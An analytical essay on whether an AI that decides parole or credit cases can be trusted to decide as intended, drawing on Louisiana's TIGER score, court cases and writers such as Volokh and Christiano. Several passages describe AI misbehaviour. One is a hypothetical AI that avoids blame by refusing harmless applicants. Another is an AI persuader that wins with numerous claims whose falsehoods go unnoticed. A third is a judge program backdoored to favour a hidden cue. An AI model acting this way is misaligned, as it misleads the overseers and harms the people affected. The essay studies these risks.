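# Whether an Advanced AI That Decides a Person's Fate Can Be Trusted to Decide as Intended

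## What it means for an AI to make the decision it was supposed to make

Software already helps decide whether a bank lends to someone, an agency pays them a benefit, or a prison releases them early. Some of it only saves officials time. In Britain, according to The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), a tool called Justice Transcribe is speeding up the probation service's decisions in a scheme that will free some 4,500 prisoners before their sentences end. Louisiana has gone further and can deny a prisoner a parole hearing based solely on a computed risk score. Oversight is harder when an AI knows more than the people overseeing it, because they can no longer check its decisions simply by redoing the work. This problem belongs partly to law, partly to the theory of knowledge, and partly to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems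 do what people want.

A parole board that receives 10,000 applications a year might let an AI decide all of them. By comparison, Louisiana's board held 1,785 hearings in the two years before January 2024, according to the investigative newsroom ProPublica. The board could give its AI one of two instructions. Instruction A is to release every applicant who would not commit a new violent offence and refuse the rest. Instruction B is to release an applicant whenever that serves the interests of justice.

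The board is the AI's *principal*, the person or institution it decides for. The applicant is the *affected person*, who did not write the instruction and cannot change it. A *verifier* checks decisions, and might be a judge, a panel, a program or a second AI. *Ground truth* is the correct answer, where there is one, that a verifier scores a decision against. There seems to be one under instruction A, since an applicant either would or would not commit a violent offence. But under instruction B, two people could agree on every fact about an applicant and still disagree about what justice requires. A *track record* is the system's past decisions, scored as right or wrong.

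The *intended decision* is the one the AI was supposed to make, and that phrase stays incomplete until somebody names the standard.

### Three standards, one applicant

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things with which a designer might align an AI: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. For a delegated decision about somebody else, three standards matter most: the wording of the instruction, what a competent human in the same position would have decided, and what the principal would endorse on reflection, knowing the relevant facts. The third is close to Gabriel's informed preferences.

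An invented applicant shows how much these can differ. He is 61 and has served 22 years for killing a shopkeeper during a robbery. His disciplinary record is clean, the warden supports him, and he plans to live with his sister. The AI has worked out that within a year of release he would quarrel with his sister's husband and break the man's nose, which nobody could have predicted from the file.

The wording of instruction A requires the AI to refuse him release, because breaking someone's nose is a new violent offence. A competent panel reading the file would release him. If the board saw the forecast and reflected on it, it might well release him only on condition that he live somewhere else, so that the quarrel never happens. The board had robberies and killings in mind when it wrote "violent offence". Whether he "would" offend also depends on the terms of his release, which instruction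 A doesn't specify.

In the example, the right decision depends on how the AI should treat its extra knowledge. If it must decide as a competent human would have, it has to set aside whatever the human could not have known, and the more it knows, the more it has to set aside. If it must instead decide as the board would on reflection, it can use everything it knows, but it has to estimate a judgment that the board has not yet made.

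The wording of instruction B settles much less. "The interests of justice" requires judgment, so the AI has to fall back on what a competent human would decide or what the board would endorse. Some discretion is unavoidable. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) points out that successful delegation requires the principal to give the agent enough discretion as well as to share enough of its goals. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which draws on the law of agency, considers subjecting that discretion to a duty of loyalty to the principal, and training agents to be uncertain about the principal's goals so that they ask. At this volume, asking would add to the board's work. An AI that asked about one application in twenty would send the board 500 questions a year, more than half the number of hearings that Louisiana's board used to hold annually.

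Louisiana also has a real case in which the standards diverge. Under a 2024 law, only prisoners rated low-risk by a scoring tool called TIGER can go before the parole board. In April 2025, ProPublica, working with the newsroom Verite News, reported on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges. Two months before his hearing, officials wrote to him that his moderate score had made him ineligible. Most of the factors in the score come from a prisoner's past, such as age at first arrest and earlier parole revocations, and nothing Alexander had done in prison could lower it. In 2021, before the law changed, the board had heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history. It voted unanimously to release him, and in nearly four years he had not violated his parole.

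Allen's success does not prove the score wrong. A tool of this kind can estimate that 40 people in a group of 100 will reoffend without identifying which 40, and Allen may have been one of the other 60. But the two cases do show that the wording of a rule and the judgment of a competent board can lead to opposite outcomes for very similar men. It is harder to say, even here, what the principal would endorse on reflection. One of TIGER's creators said its purpose was to direct counselling and training to the prisoners who most needed them, while the board's executive director has said that the 2024 reforms "reflect the will of the citizens of Louisiana."

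"What a competent human would decide" also depends on the human. In its later analysis, ProPublica found that two members of the Louisiana board had voted for parole in about 21% of their cases, while the chair had voted for it at nearly twice that rate. The board assigns members to cases at random, so differences between their cases are unlikely to explain the gap. An AI that matched one of these members perfectly would often fail to match another, which is one reason people dispute which standard to use.

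### When an answer is a decision

A cautious board might keep the decision for itself and let the AI only advise. Writers on AI safety call such a system an *oracle*, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The board would ask whether an applicant would commit a violent offence, read the answer, and rule.

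How much a person's final say matters depends on how often their ruling departs from the AI's answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose how it weighted the inputs, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that, on those facts, the score played a determining role and producing it was already a decision under European data protection law. The court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score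 to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not have that information.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, observed that it was far from obvious that a score could count as a decision, and that the CJEU had relied on the referring court's description of how lenders use such scores. The ruling interprets one regulation and does not settle what a decision is in general, but its test carries over to parole, where an oracle's answer amounts to a decision once people routinely follow it. Whether the answer is a decision therefore depends on how people use it, which can change without any change to the software.

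TIGER went through such a change. Louisiana officials began using its scores in parole cases in 2018. Some board members then refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score. Others, such as the former judge Tony Marabella, gave more weight to what a prisoner had accomplished inside. The score was already deciding cases for the stricter members, and the 2024 law made a moderate or high score rule out parole in every case. Prisoners with a low score get a hearing, but they can still be refused.

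The board could instead ask its oracle what the board itself would decide. A *predicted decision* is an AI's forecast of what a given human would decide, used in place of that human's decision. Predicted decisions appear to offer a competent human's judgment in more cases than any human could handle, but past rulings don't fully determine the rule behind them. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals can fit the same observed behaviour, and that behaviour reveals little about situations that seldom arise. Two AIs could therefore reproduce all of the board's past rulings and still disagree about the next unusual applicant.

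The forecast can also make itself true. If the board adopts whatever the AI predicts, the AI will be correct whether it answers "the board will refuse him" or "the board will release him". In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) regard questions of this type as the worst to ask, because the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it. Their remedy is to score an oracle only on answers that nobody reads.

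### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose the AI refuses to release the man of 61. The board receives the same one-word answer whatever the reason for the refusal. The AI may lack the ability to judge him, and so have misread his record and predicted another robbery. It may be pursuing something other than what the board asked for. Perhaps its training penalised releases that led to bad headlines, and it now avoids blame by refusing anyone with a notorious crime, even those it judges harmless. Or it may have correctly predicted the broken nose and followed instruction A exactly, in which case the board asked for the wrong thing.

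Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, explains why ability and aim need separate treatment. He calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant who buys someone apples, wrongly thinking they prefer them to oranges, is still aligned by this definition because the assistant was trying to get what the person wanted. Knowing more would make the assistant more useful but not more aligned. Greater ability alone therefore prevents only the failures caused by a lack of ability. An AI that understands parole applicants far better than the board does will seldom misread a record, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes will come from a wrong aim or a wrong request. The board will have more trouble spotting those mistakes because it knows less than the AI.

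Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine, and he warns against equating a system's motives with the objective it was trained on. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that humans aim for fitness. Similarly, rewarding an AI for following instruction A does not show that the AI aims to follow it.

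Gabriel gives two examples of asking for the wrong thing. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. In the computer game CoastRunners, developers trained an AI to maximise its score in a boat race, and it circled endlessly collecting points and never finished the course. *Aligned with Whom?* says that principals have to work out what their goals are and then convey them correctly, and a request can go wrong at either stage. A board fails at the first stage if it never considers whether a punch should count, and at the second if it knows the answer but still writes "violent offence".

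Better data and more testing help with missing ability, correcting a wrong aim requires changes to the training, and only the board can rewrite a bad instruction. The diagnosis also depends on what the legislature wanted. If it wanted instruction A, it asked for the wrong thing by using TIGER's general score. In 2021 Louisiana State University (LSU), which developed TIGER with the state, described separate predictions for violent, drug and property crimes as still in development. If the legislature wanted fewer people on parole, however, it got what it wanted, since monthly releases fell from an average of 32 in 2023 to six after the law took effect.

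### Relying on a system and trusting it

People rely on many things they do not trust in any richer sense. Tshilidzi Marwala's essay *When We Let Machines Decide What's True* (United Nations University, 2026) gives the example of an aspirin tablet. A patient accepts that it contains 100 milligrams because of calibrated instruments, traceable standards and strict verification, with people answerable for each. To *rely* on a system is to act on the expectation that it will keep performing as it has. This requires evidence of regular performance and some assurance that conditions have not changed, but it does not depend on the system's aims, if it has any.

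To *trust* a system, in this sense, is to expect it to do what its principal wants because that is its aim, even in cases nobody has tested. An AI whose aim is slightly off, such as one that avoids blame, may agree with an AI that follows instruction A on thousands of ordinary applications, and a board could rely on either of them for those. But the two would decide differently about the notorious prisoner who has become harmless, and a board that had only relied on the AI would have no particular reason to expect the right answer there. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to attribute motives to machines will reply that reliance is all anyone can have, so the board should use the AI only for the kinds of application that somebody has tested it on.

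Either attitude needs grounds that somebody can examine. In Massachusetts, a man named Rodriguez, imprisoned for decades for a crime he committed at 16, challenged the parole board's reliance on a tool that rated him a high risk. According to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022), a statement by a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, the board would not let him or the public examine how the tool treated his age or good behaviour, or whether anyone had tested its accuracy. The state's highest court held that it could review whether the board had considered certain factors, but not how. A board that hands 10,000 applications to an AI that knows more than it does faces the same questions of what would justify confidence that the AI decides as intended, and who is able to check.

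## The view that results are enough

One answer to the parole board is that it does not need to know how the AI reaches its decisions, as long as they are good. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) defends this view for judges, using a thought experiment about programs that did not exist when he wrote. He argues that people should judge an AI by its output and disregard its method, just as a hospital should use a program that diagnoses illnesses reliably enough, whether or not anyone would call it intelligent. They should compare the output with the work of the humans the AI would replace, and on questions of law the test should be which is more persuasive. He concludes that once an AI drafts decisions well enough, courts should let it make them.

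Volokh uses "output" to mean both the verdict and the written opinion defending it. He expects an AI judge to write an opinion for each decision, whereas human judges frequently rule in one line. People may accept a ruling without reasons from a human judge because they know something of the judge's character, but with an AI they have only the written reasons to rely on.

Much of the view's appeal comes from concern for the people whom human judges fail. Suppose the human members of a parole board would wrongly refuse 300 applicants a year and the AI would wrongly refuse 200. If the board keeps the human members because it cannot follow how the AI decides, 100 more people a year stay in prison who should have been released, and it would be little comfort to them that a person made the mistake.

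### A contest with ordinary board members

Volokh names his test after John Henry, the railway worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill, beat it and died. The railway could not hire a crew of John Henrys, so it only needed a drill that outperformed an average crew. In the Modified John Henry Test, the program and about ten average performers in some field do the same ten or so tasks. If nobody can measure the results objectively, a panel of about ten experts evaluates the work without knowing which work is the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human. The panel need not be unanimous, and a cautious organiser can require a supermajority.

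A board following instruction B, which is to release an applicant whenever that serves the interests of justice, could recruit ten ordinary parole board members and pick ten old applications. Each member and the AI would write a reasoned decision on every application, 110 in all. Ten retired judges would read the decisions with the names removed and record whether each one persuaded them that its result was right. If the human members persuade the panel 70% of the time on average, the AI has to reach 70%. Volokh's numbers are only illustrative, and a board could use more than ten applications, since ten are very few to represent 10,000.

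The board would also have to choose carefully which humans to compare the AI with. Volokh says that the program must beat the average of the relevant pool, so a candidate for the Supreme Court should be compared with experienced appellate judges, not ordinary trial judges. For parole, the pool might include members who differ as much as those in Louisiana, where the chair voted for release nearly twice as often as two colleagues. An AI could match the average of such a group and still disagree with nearly everyone in it.

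Volokh chooses persuasion over correctness as the test because people disagree about what is fair or wise, and one person may find several answers to the same legal question defensible. Evaluators therefore don't have to define correctness, only say whether the opinion led them to agree with the result, which is a stricter test than whether they admire its craft. The human contestants supply something like the second of the three standards for an intended decision, what a competent human would decide. The panel's agreement is closer to the third, what the principal would endorse on reflection, though a panel that reads an opinion once may not have reflected much.

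Volokh bases a design for the AI on the same criterion. The AI writes the most persuasive opinion it can for every possible result, then picks the result whose opinion is most persuasive to a given audience. For the 61-year-old man in the earlier example, it might write one opinion refusing release, one granting it, and one granting it on condition that he live away from his sister's husband. If it predicts that these would persuade 40%, 75% and 60% of the panel, respectively, it releases him without the condition.

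That would be unfortunate, because the AI correctly predicted the broken nose. Nothing in the file supports the prediction, so a panel might well dismiss it as speculation, and an AI built to persuade would learn to leave it out. Volokh sees a related problem when judges must predict the effects of a new legal rule. An AI could win the test because its predictions match the evaluators' own errors. He still thinks the test is the best measure available, since human judges have the same weakness. But where the AI predicts more accurately than the panel, it can lose the test for including those predictions.

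He treats fact-finding differently. To test how well an AI can tell whether a witness is lying, he would give it and several experienced judges documents, forensic summaries and recordings of testimony from cases in which the truth is known, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later, and score them all on accuracy. He admits that such cases do not represent all factual disputes, since many have no sure answer. But he asks why anyone should trust the AI less than the judges on the doubtful cases if it did as well as they did on the clear ones.

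Instruction A, to refuse only those who would commit a new violent offence, requires this second kind of test. The board could give the AI old files as they stood on the day of the hearing and compare its forecasts with what the released prisoners went on to do. It could not check the forecasts for prisoners it refused, because it does not know what they would have done if released.

### From drafting decisions to making them

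Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually. The AI would start as a staff attorney, a lawyer who drafts opinions for a judge to edit and sign. If judges found that they almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also passed the test, they would let it decide alone. He compares this to a law firm, where a partner checks each of an associate's briefs until the firm makes the associate a partner and largely stops checking. He calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. Businesses could try the AI earlier as an arbitrator, because the parties to a contract can agree to use one.

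A parole board might read all 10,000 of the AI's drafts for a year, change 40, and then stop reading. In one sense this would change little, because under the European court's reasoning about credit scores, an output that people almost always follow can already count as a decision. But the board would no longer make corrections, which were its ongoing evidence of how well the AI was doing. Even that evidence was ambiguous, since so few changes could mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the board had stopped reading them carefully.

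Some critics think no amount of success would make the AI a judge. Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, argue that judging means following rules, and that following a rule requires living among people who share it and feeling bound by it. Volokh answers with two imaginary judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules written by its programmers. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against the precedents, which hardly looks like following rules. If the panel finds Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal. He says the same about compassion, since the panel can rate the opinions for that too.

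He also points out that a board could give the AI the same application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and erase its memory of the first version before it decides the second. Nobody can reliably run this test on a human member, who would remember the case. For this kind of bias, at least, the board could learn more about the AI from its results than it will ever learn about its own members.

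### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Volokh's first principle fits *process reliabilism*, a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees rain through a window is justified in believing that it is raining even if they know nothing about optics.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapt the theory to computer simulations. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea of *epistemic opacity*. A process is opaque to someone who does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe its result. Durán and Formanek treat the computation as an argument in which each step helps to justify the conclusion. They say that a person may not know the steps because the computer generates and discards them too fast to see, or because there are too many to check. Someone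 who understands a computer's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no human could do this for most scientific computing. Humphreys calls such processes *essentially* opaque.

If justification required checking every step, nobody would be justified in believing these results. Durán and Formanek drop the requirement and look for evidence of reliability outside the computation. They name four sources:

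- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes what its designers meant and whether its output fits the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions
- the history of earlier successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

Strictly speaking, reliabilism says that a reliable process justifies a belief even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. That may be enough for someone who looks outside and believes it is raining, but a public body that imprisons people must be able to show that its process is reliable. The four sources are therefore more useful to a parole board than the theory alone.

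How much these methods help depends on the case. Durán and Formanek think much of their account extends beyond simulations, provided the right methods for establishing reliability are in place. A weather simulation starts from physical equations that scientists understand, and they can check its forecast against the next day's weather. An AI trained on old parole files has no such equations behind it. The parole board can check the AI's predictions against the conduct of released prisoners, but it can't find out how the prisoners it refused would have behaved. Expert knowledge is also least useful for checking the AI when it has learned things the experts don't know.

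### Giving up one's own judgment

Even if the board has good evidence that the AI is more reliable than its own members, it might want to weigh the AI's answer against its own opinion. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out an argument against doing so, which he traces to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski. The argument is that if an authority reliably outperforms someone, that person will be right most often by replacing their own reasons with the authority's verdict, and any compromise risks making them less accurate. Lange uses the term *AI Preemptionism* for the view that people should treat a recognised AI authority this way.

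Compromising with the AI can make a board's decisions less accurate. In a hypothetical example, the AI judges 90 of every 100 applicants correctly, the board judges 70 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 34 applicants, and the AI will be correct on 27 of those and the board on seven. The board would get 90 decisions right if it always followed the AI, but only 80 if it sided with the AI in half of the disagreements.

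Averaging numerical estimates can do similar damage. If the AI's estimates of risk typically miss by 5 percentage points and the board's by 15, and the misses are unrelated, a simple average of the two typically misses by about 8. Some of the errors cancel out, but the board's are so large that the average is still less accurate than the AI's estimates alone.

However, the argument has a gap, because a less accurate board can still improve on the AI's results if its errors are independent of the AI's. If the board gave its own estimate a weight of only one tenth, the typical miss would fall to about 4.7 points, slightly better than the AI alone, though the board would have to know how little weight to give itself. The gain could be much larger in the 34 cases where the two disagreed. If the board could recognise the seven in which it was right, it would get 97 decisions right instead of 90.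 The argument is therefore strongest for a board that cannot tell when it is right and the AI is wrong.

Lange himself rejects AI Preemptionism and thinks people should treat an AI's output as one reason among others. He raises three objections, all familiar from debates about human experts, and thinks they are more serious for AI.

One objection is *uncritical deference*. An authority can overlook something that a layperson knows. Because the AI has such a good record and nobody can see what it took into account, people may assume that it has already considered whatever they know. A board member who has heard that the sister's husband has moved out might say nothing, assuming the AI has allowed for it. This objection applies even if only results matter, since the silence makes the decision less accurate. A better procedure could reduce the problem, for example by requiring members to enter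 any new fact before the AI decides.

Lange's second worry is *entrenchment*, in which people who have learned to trust a bad authority lose the means of finding out that it is bad. He argues that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-contradiction that give human experts away. This is less true of language models that write out their reasoning and express doubt, although what they write may not reflect how they reached the answer. The larger danger for Volokh's test is that the evaluators may change. Volokh remarks in a footnote that if AI replaced all junior lawyers, there might be no human lawyers left some decades later to edit its work. Similarly, a panel of retired judges who had spent their careers reading AI opinions would be a weak check on the next AI.

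The remaining objection is that deferring to an AI can leave people without grounds for their beliefs, as when a doctor drops their own reasoning for an AI's diagnosis without learning which features the AI relied on. Lange calls this dependence without understanding. Someone who cares only about results can answer that the patient wanted the right diagnosis and got it. That answer is weaker for a parole board, which may have to defend a refusal to the prisoner.

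### Persuaded of the wrong result

Volokh's persuasion criterion works well only if right results are easier to argue for than wrong ones. Experiments now give some idea of how persuasive AI can be, and why. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

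Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary members of the public moved participants 4.7 points towards the stance. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3. The AI systems moved them about 13 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI for about eight hours and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters then reached 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

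In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

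Volokh anticipated the worry that an AI might persuade people against their better judgment. His panel would consist of retired judges, who have decades of practice resisting trained persuaders and should be good at discarding improper appeals to emotion. If the AI does persuade them, he says, they have accepted its reasoning, and nobody can reasonably ask more of an opinion.

Retired judges would probably do better than online volunteers. They would also be comparing written opinions for different results, which is fairer than a chat with someone arguing for one side. In the experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who already knew more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But Volokh's defence addresses emotional manipulation, and the experiments suggest that the bigger risk is a large number of plausible factual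 claims. Long experience helps a judge notice an appeal to pity, though even an experienced judge has to look up 37 statements to find the false ones.

Volokh could reply that human judges also write persuasive opinions for wrong results, but the comparison is fair only if humans and the AI are equally good at making wrong results persuasive. For example, human members might decide 80 of 100 applications correctly, and the panel might accept 64 of those opinions and six of the 20 wrong ones. The AI might decide only 70 correctly but write more persuasively, so that the panel accepts 63 of its correct decisions and 18 of its 30 wrong ones. The panel would then accept 81 of the AI's opinions and 70 of the humans', even though the AI made 50% more mistakes.

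A board could make this less likely by limiting every contestant to the same length, having someone check each factual claim against the file, and asking the panel for its verdict again some months later. When Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If opinions affect a panel similarly, its initial agreement is poor evidence of what it would endorse on reflection.

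Even a perfect panel could miss a fault that its test cases never triggered. Volokh makes protection against hacking a condition of his proposal, because someone could alter an AI judge to rule in their favour when a case contains a particular cue and to decide every other case normally. He thinks such an attack would be more profitable than bribing a human judge, because one program might handle a large share of a jurisdiction's cases. He suggests auditing the code, but expects successful AI judges to depend on machine learning that people cannot easily read. He also suggests letting several separately designed programs vote. That would protect against an attack on one of them, though programs that had all learned from the same past parole files could still share a fault.

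## The view that a decision must rest on the right reasons

Most objections to judging an AI by its results concern mistakes. But some people would refuse to let an AI decide parole cases even if it always ruled exactly as a good human panel would. They think a ruling about someone's freedom must be made for the right reasons, and that a machine that reaches the right ruling some other way has not done a judge's job.

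### A refusal from 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, gave a famous early version of this refusal. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its DOCTOR script imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build the program, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. D'Amato's *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977) retells the story and quotes three doctors who expected such a system to handle several hundred patients an hour. Such enthusiasm horrified Weizenbaum, who argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, including judging.

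Weizenbaum allowed that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). John McCarthy, another pioneer of AI, read Weizenbaum's book as claiming that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that he had set no limit on their intelligence. He claimed that a computer learns about the world differently from a person, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. McCarthy also saw no objection to machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and asked what the patient loses by it.

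The book contains two different grounds for refusing. In a longer extract that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum says that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise computer. The "always and necessarily" claim is much stronger and needs an argument about what a machine's basis for a decision could ever be.

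### The Martian and the syntax monster

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) imagines a court that must decide whether Tom should pay Chris ten shillings, and two creatures that could replace the judge. The first, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is a Martian who knows the position of every particle and the laws that govern them. From these it calculates the ink marks that a human judge's ruling would have left on the page. The second, a syntax monster, uses statistical patterns in existing texts, including the parties' filings, to calculate the words the judge would have written. Each creature, in its own imagined world, always predicts the ruling word for word.

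Tom loses and asks why he ought to pay. The Martian can truthfully answer only that particles were arranged so that the court's printer would produce a ruling against him. The monster can answer only that certain words tend to appear where certain other words have appeared. Neither answer gives Tom a reason to pay. A human judge could tell him that he had promised to and that the law enforces such promises. If she said instead that she ruled against him because she had missed lunch, Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

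The creatures' rulings do contain legal reasons, since they match what the judge would have written. But those reasons are part of what the creatures predicted, and had no role in how they reached the result. The full argument runs as follows:

1. In any legal system worth having, a judge must decide on a basis that could at least count as a justification, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value.
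2. Physical causes and statistical correlations cannot count as a justification, however well they predict.
3. AI systems reach their outputs through correlations, perhaps with some causal inference.
4. An AI's ruling therefore lacks the required basis, even if it is identical to a good judge's.

The first premise is easy to satisfy, because the basis for a decision need not be a good one. A judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets the standard, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds in a footnote that even a tyrant's whim would. He counts the low standard as a strength, because almost any human court can meet it. But it is also awkward, since most prisoners would rather have their case decided by a perfectly accurate machine than by a tyrant.

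The argument depends heavily on its third premise, which Ebrahimi Afrouzi applies to all data-driven AI, present and future. One of his examples is a system that flags hate speech by predicting which posts a human moderator would flag. Researchers found that such a system does better if it learns from people's judgments about whether a post breaks the rule, rather than whether it contains hate speech, because people are more lenient when judging whether a post breaks the rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the researchers merely found a better predictor. In his view, more data and computing power can make an AI more accurate, but it will still be predicting what people would regard as correct. He does not assume that AI is unconscious, that nobody can inspect its workings, or that it fails to understand words. He says an AI that decided for reasons of its own would be fictional and have nothing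 to do with computation.

### Decisions that need no reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi would let the monster do other jobs. It could replace an economist, whose market forecasts rest on correlations anyway, or a newspaper's literary critic, because nothing important depends on why the critic liked a novel. He does not object to traffic lights or breathalysers either. The law requires drivers to stop when the light is red, and the light is only part of that requirement.

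The argument applies in full to the parole board's instruction B, which requires the AI to judge what the interests of justice demand. Under instruction A, the board has already decided that people who would commit a new violent offence should stay in prison, and it needs only a forecast. The AI's role then looks much like the economist's or the breathalyser's. The argument may not apply to Louisiana's 2024 law for a similar reason, because an official who has to tell a prisoner why he cannot have a hearing can cite the rule that only those with a low TIGER score are eligible.

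The exception is large, because a legislature could make any AI judge work like a traffic light by passing a law that anyone the AI rejects must stay in prison. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably object, since he thinks his argument already condemns payment orders that judges copy from software. But then he needs a way to distinguish a measurement that a legal rule uses from a judgment that it delegates, and a risk score has features of both.

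### 990 gatecrashers

An old puzzle about evidence suggests a different objection to risk scores, which applies even to forecasts. Of the thousand people at a show, 990 got in without paying, and nobody recorded who bought tickets. The organiser sues one spectator, chosen at random, with no evidence except that 99% of the audience did not pay. Civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold the spectator liable on that figure alone.

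Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare this kind of evidence with an eyewitness. A bus causes harm, and a witness who is right about 70% of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts readily rely on her, but they are much more reluctant to find against the company if the only evidence is that it runs 70% of the buses in town. Accuracy cannot explain this general preference for witnesses. If the organiser sued all 1,000 spectators and won, the courts would be wrong about ten people, whereas 1,000 findings based on witnesses like her would include about 300 mistakes.

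Their explanation uses the idea of *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so. But the organiser would have sued the spectator even if he had bought a ticket, because the figure would have been 989 out of 1,000.

Enoch and colleagues do not think this justifies the courts' reluctance. Their later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, discusses the worry that caring about such things for their own sake makes a fetish of knowledge. They think the reluctance is justified by its effect on incentives. If courts held spectators liable based on the overall figure, nobody would have a reason to buy a ticket, since one ticket hardly changes the figure. Evidence that depends on what each person did gives each person a reason to pay.

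Both points count against refusing a prisoner on a score like TIGER's. Calvin Alexander's score rested mostly on his past, so it would have been the same even if he had become entirely harmless. It also gave him no incentive to change.

Parole differs from the gatecrasher case in that somebody might have seen the spectator climb a fence, but nobody can witness a crime that has not happened yet. Every forecast, including a board member's hunch, draws on how other people have behaved, so a ban on statistical reasoning would rule out forecasting altogether. It is more reasonable to demand that the forecast respond to what this prisoner has done and what he is like now.

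A more capable AI could meet that demand. In the earlier example, the AI predicted that the 61-year-old man would break his brother-in-law's nose because of facts about the two men. If the 61-year-old had been calmer, it would have predicted no quarrel. An AI is sensitive by definition if it would have been right about each prisoner however he had turned out. So the puzzle is a good reason to reject crude scores, but not to reject a perfectly accurate machine.

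### Reasons a prisoner can contest

Another argument against using even a perfect machine is that a board owes the people it refuses reasons they can contest. This claim is moral and does not depend on what the law provides. Berry quotes Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has a basis for challenging it.

A prisoner who is given a reason can reply that it is false, that it is irrelevant, or that something else outweighs it. If the board told the man of 61 about the predicted quarrel, he could offer to live somewhere else, or argue that a punch was not what the board meant by a violent offence. He could do neither if the board gave him only a number. D'Amato imagines a legal computer whose whole verdict is a number, positive if the plaintiff wins and negative if the defendant does. A plaintiff who lost at -0.77 would learn that the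 law strongly favoured the defendant, but not why. The computer would still offer some help, because lawyers could type in different versions of the facts and see which ones changed the result.

Contesting a decision is valuable in large part because it can reveal mistakes, and someone who cares only about results can welcome it for that reason. If the AI makes no mistakes, defenders of the claim have to say what else the prisoner loses. Weizenbaum answered that a person is dehumanised whenever he is treated as less than a whole person. Susienka (2026) argues similarly in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that a decision to impose a life sentence or deny a life-saving treatment should come from somebody who appreciates what it means for that particular life. Otherwise the person is denied what she calls recognition respect, even if human experts agree with the AI. She concludes that people should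 have a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which.

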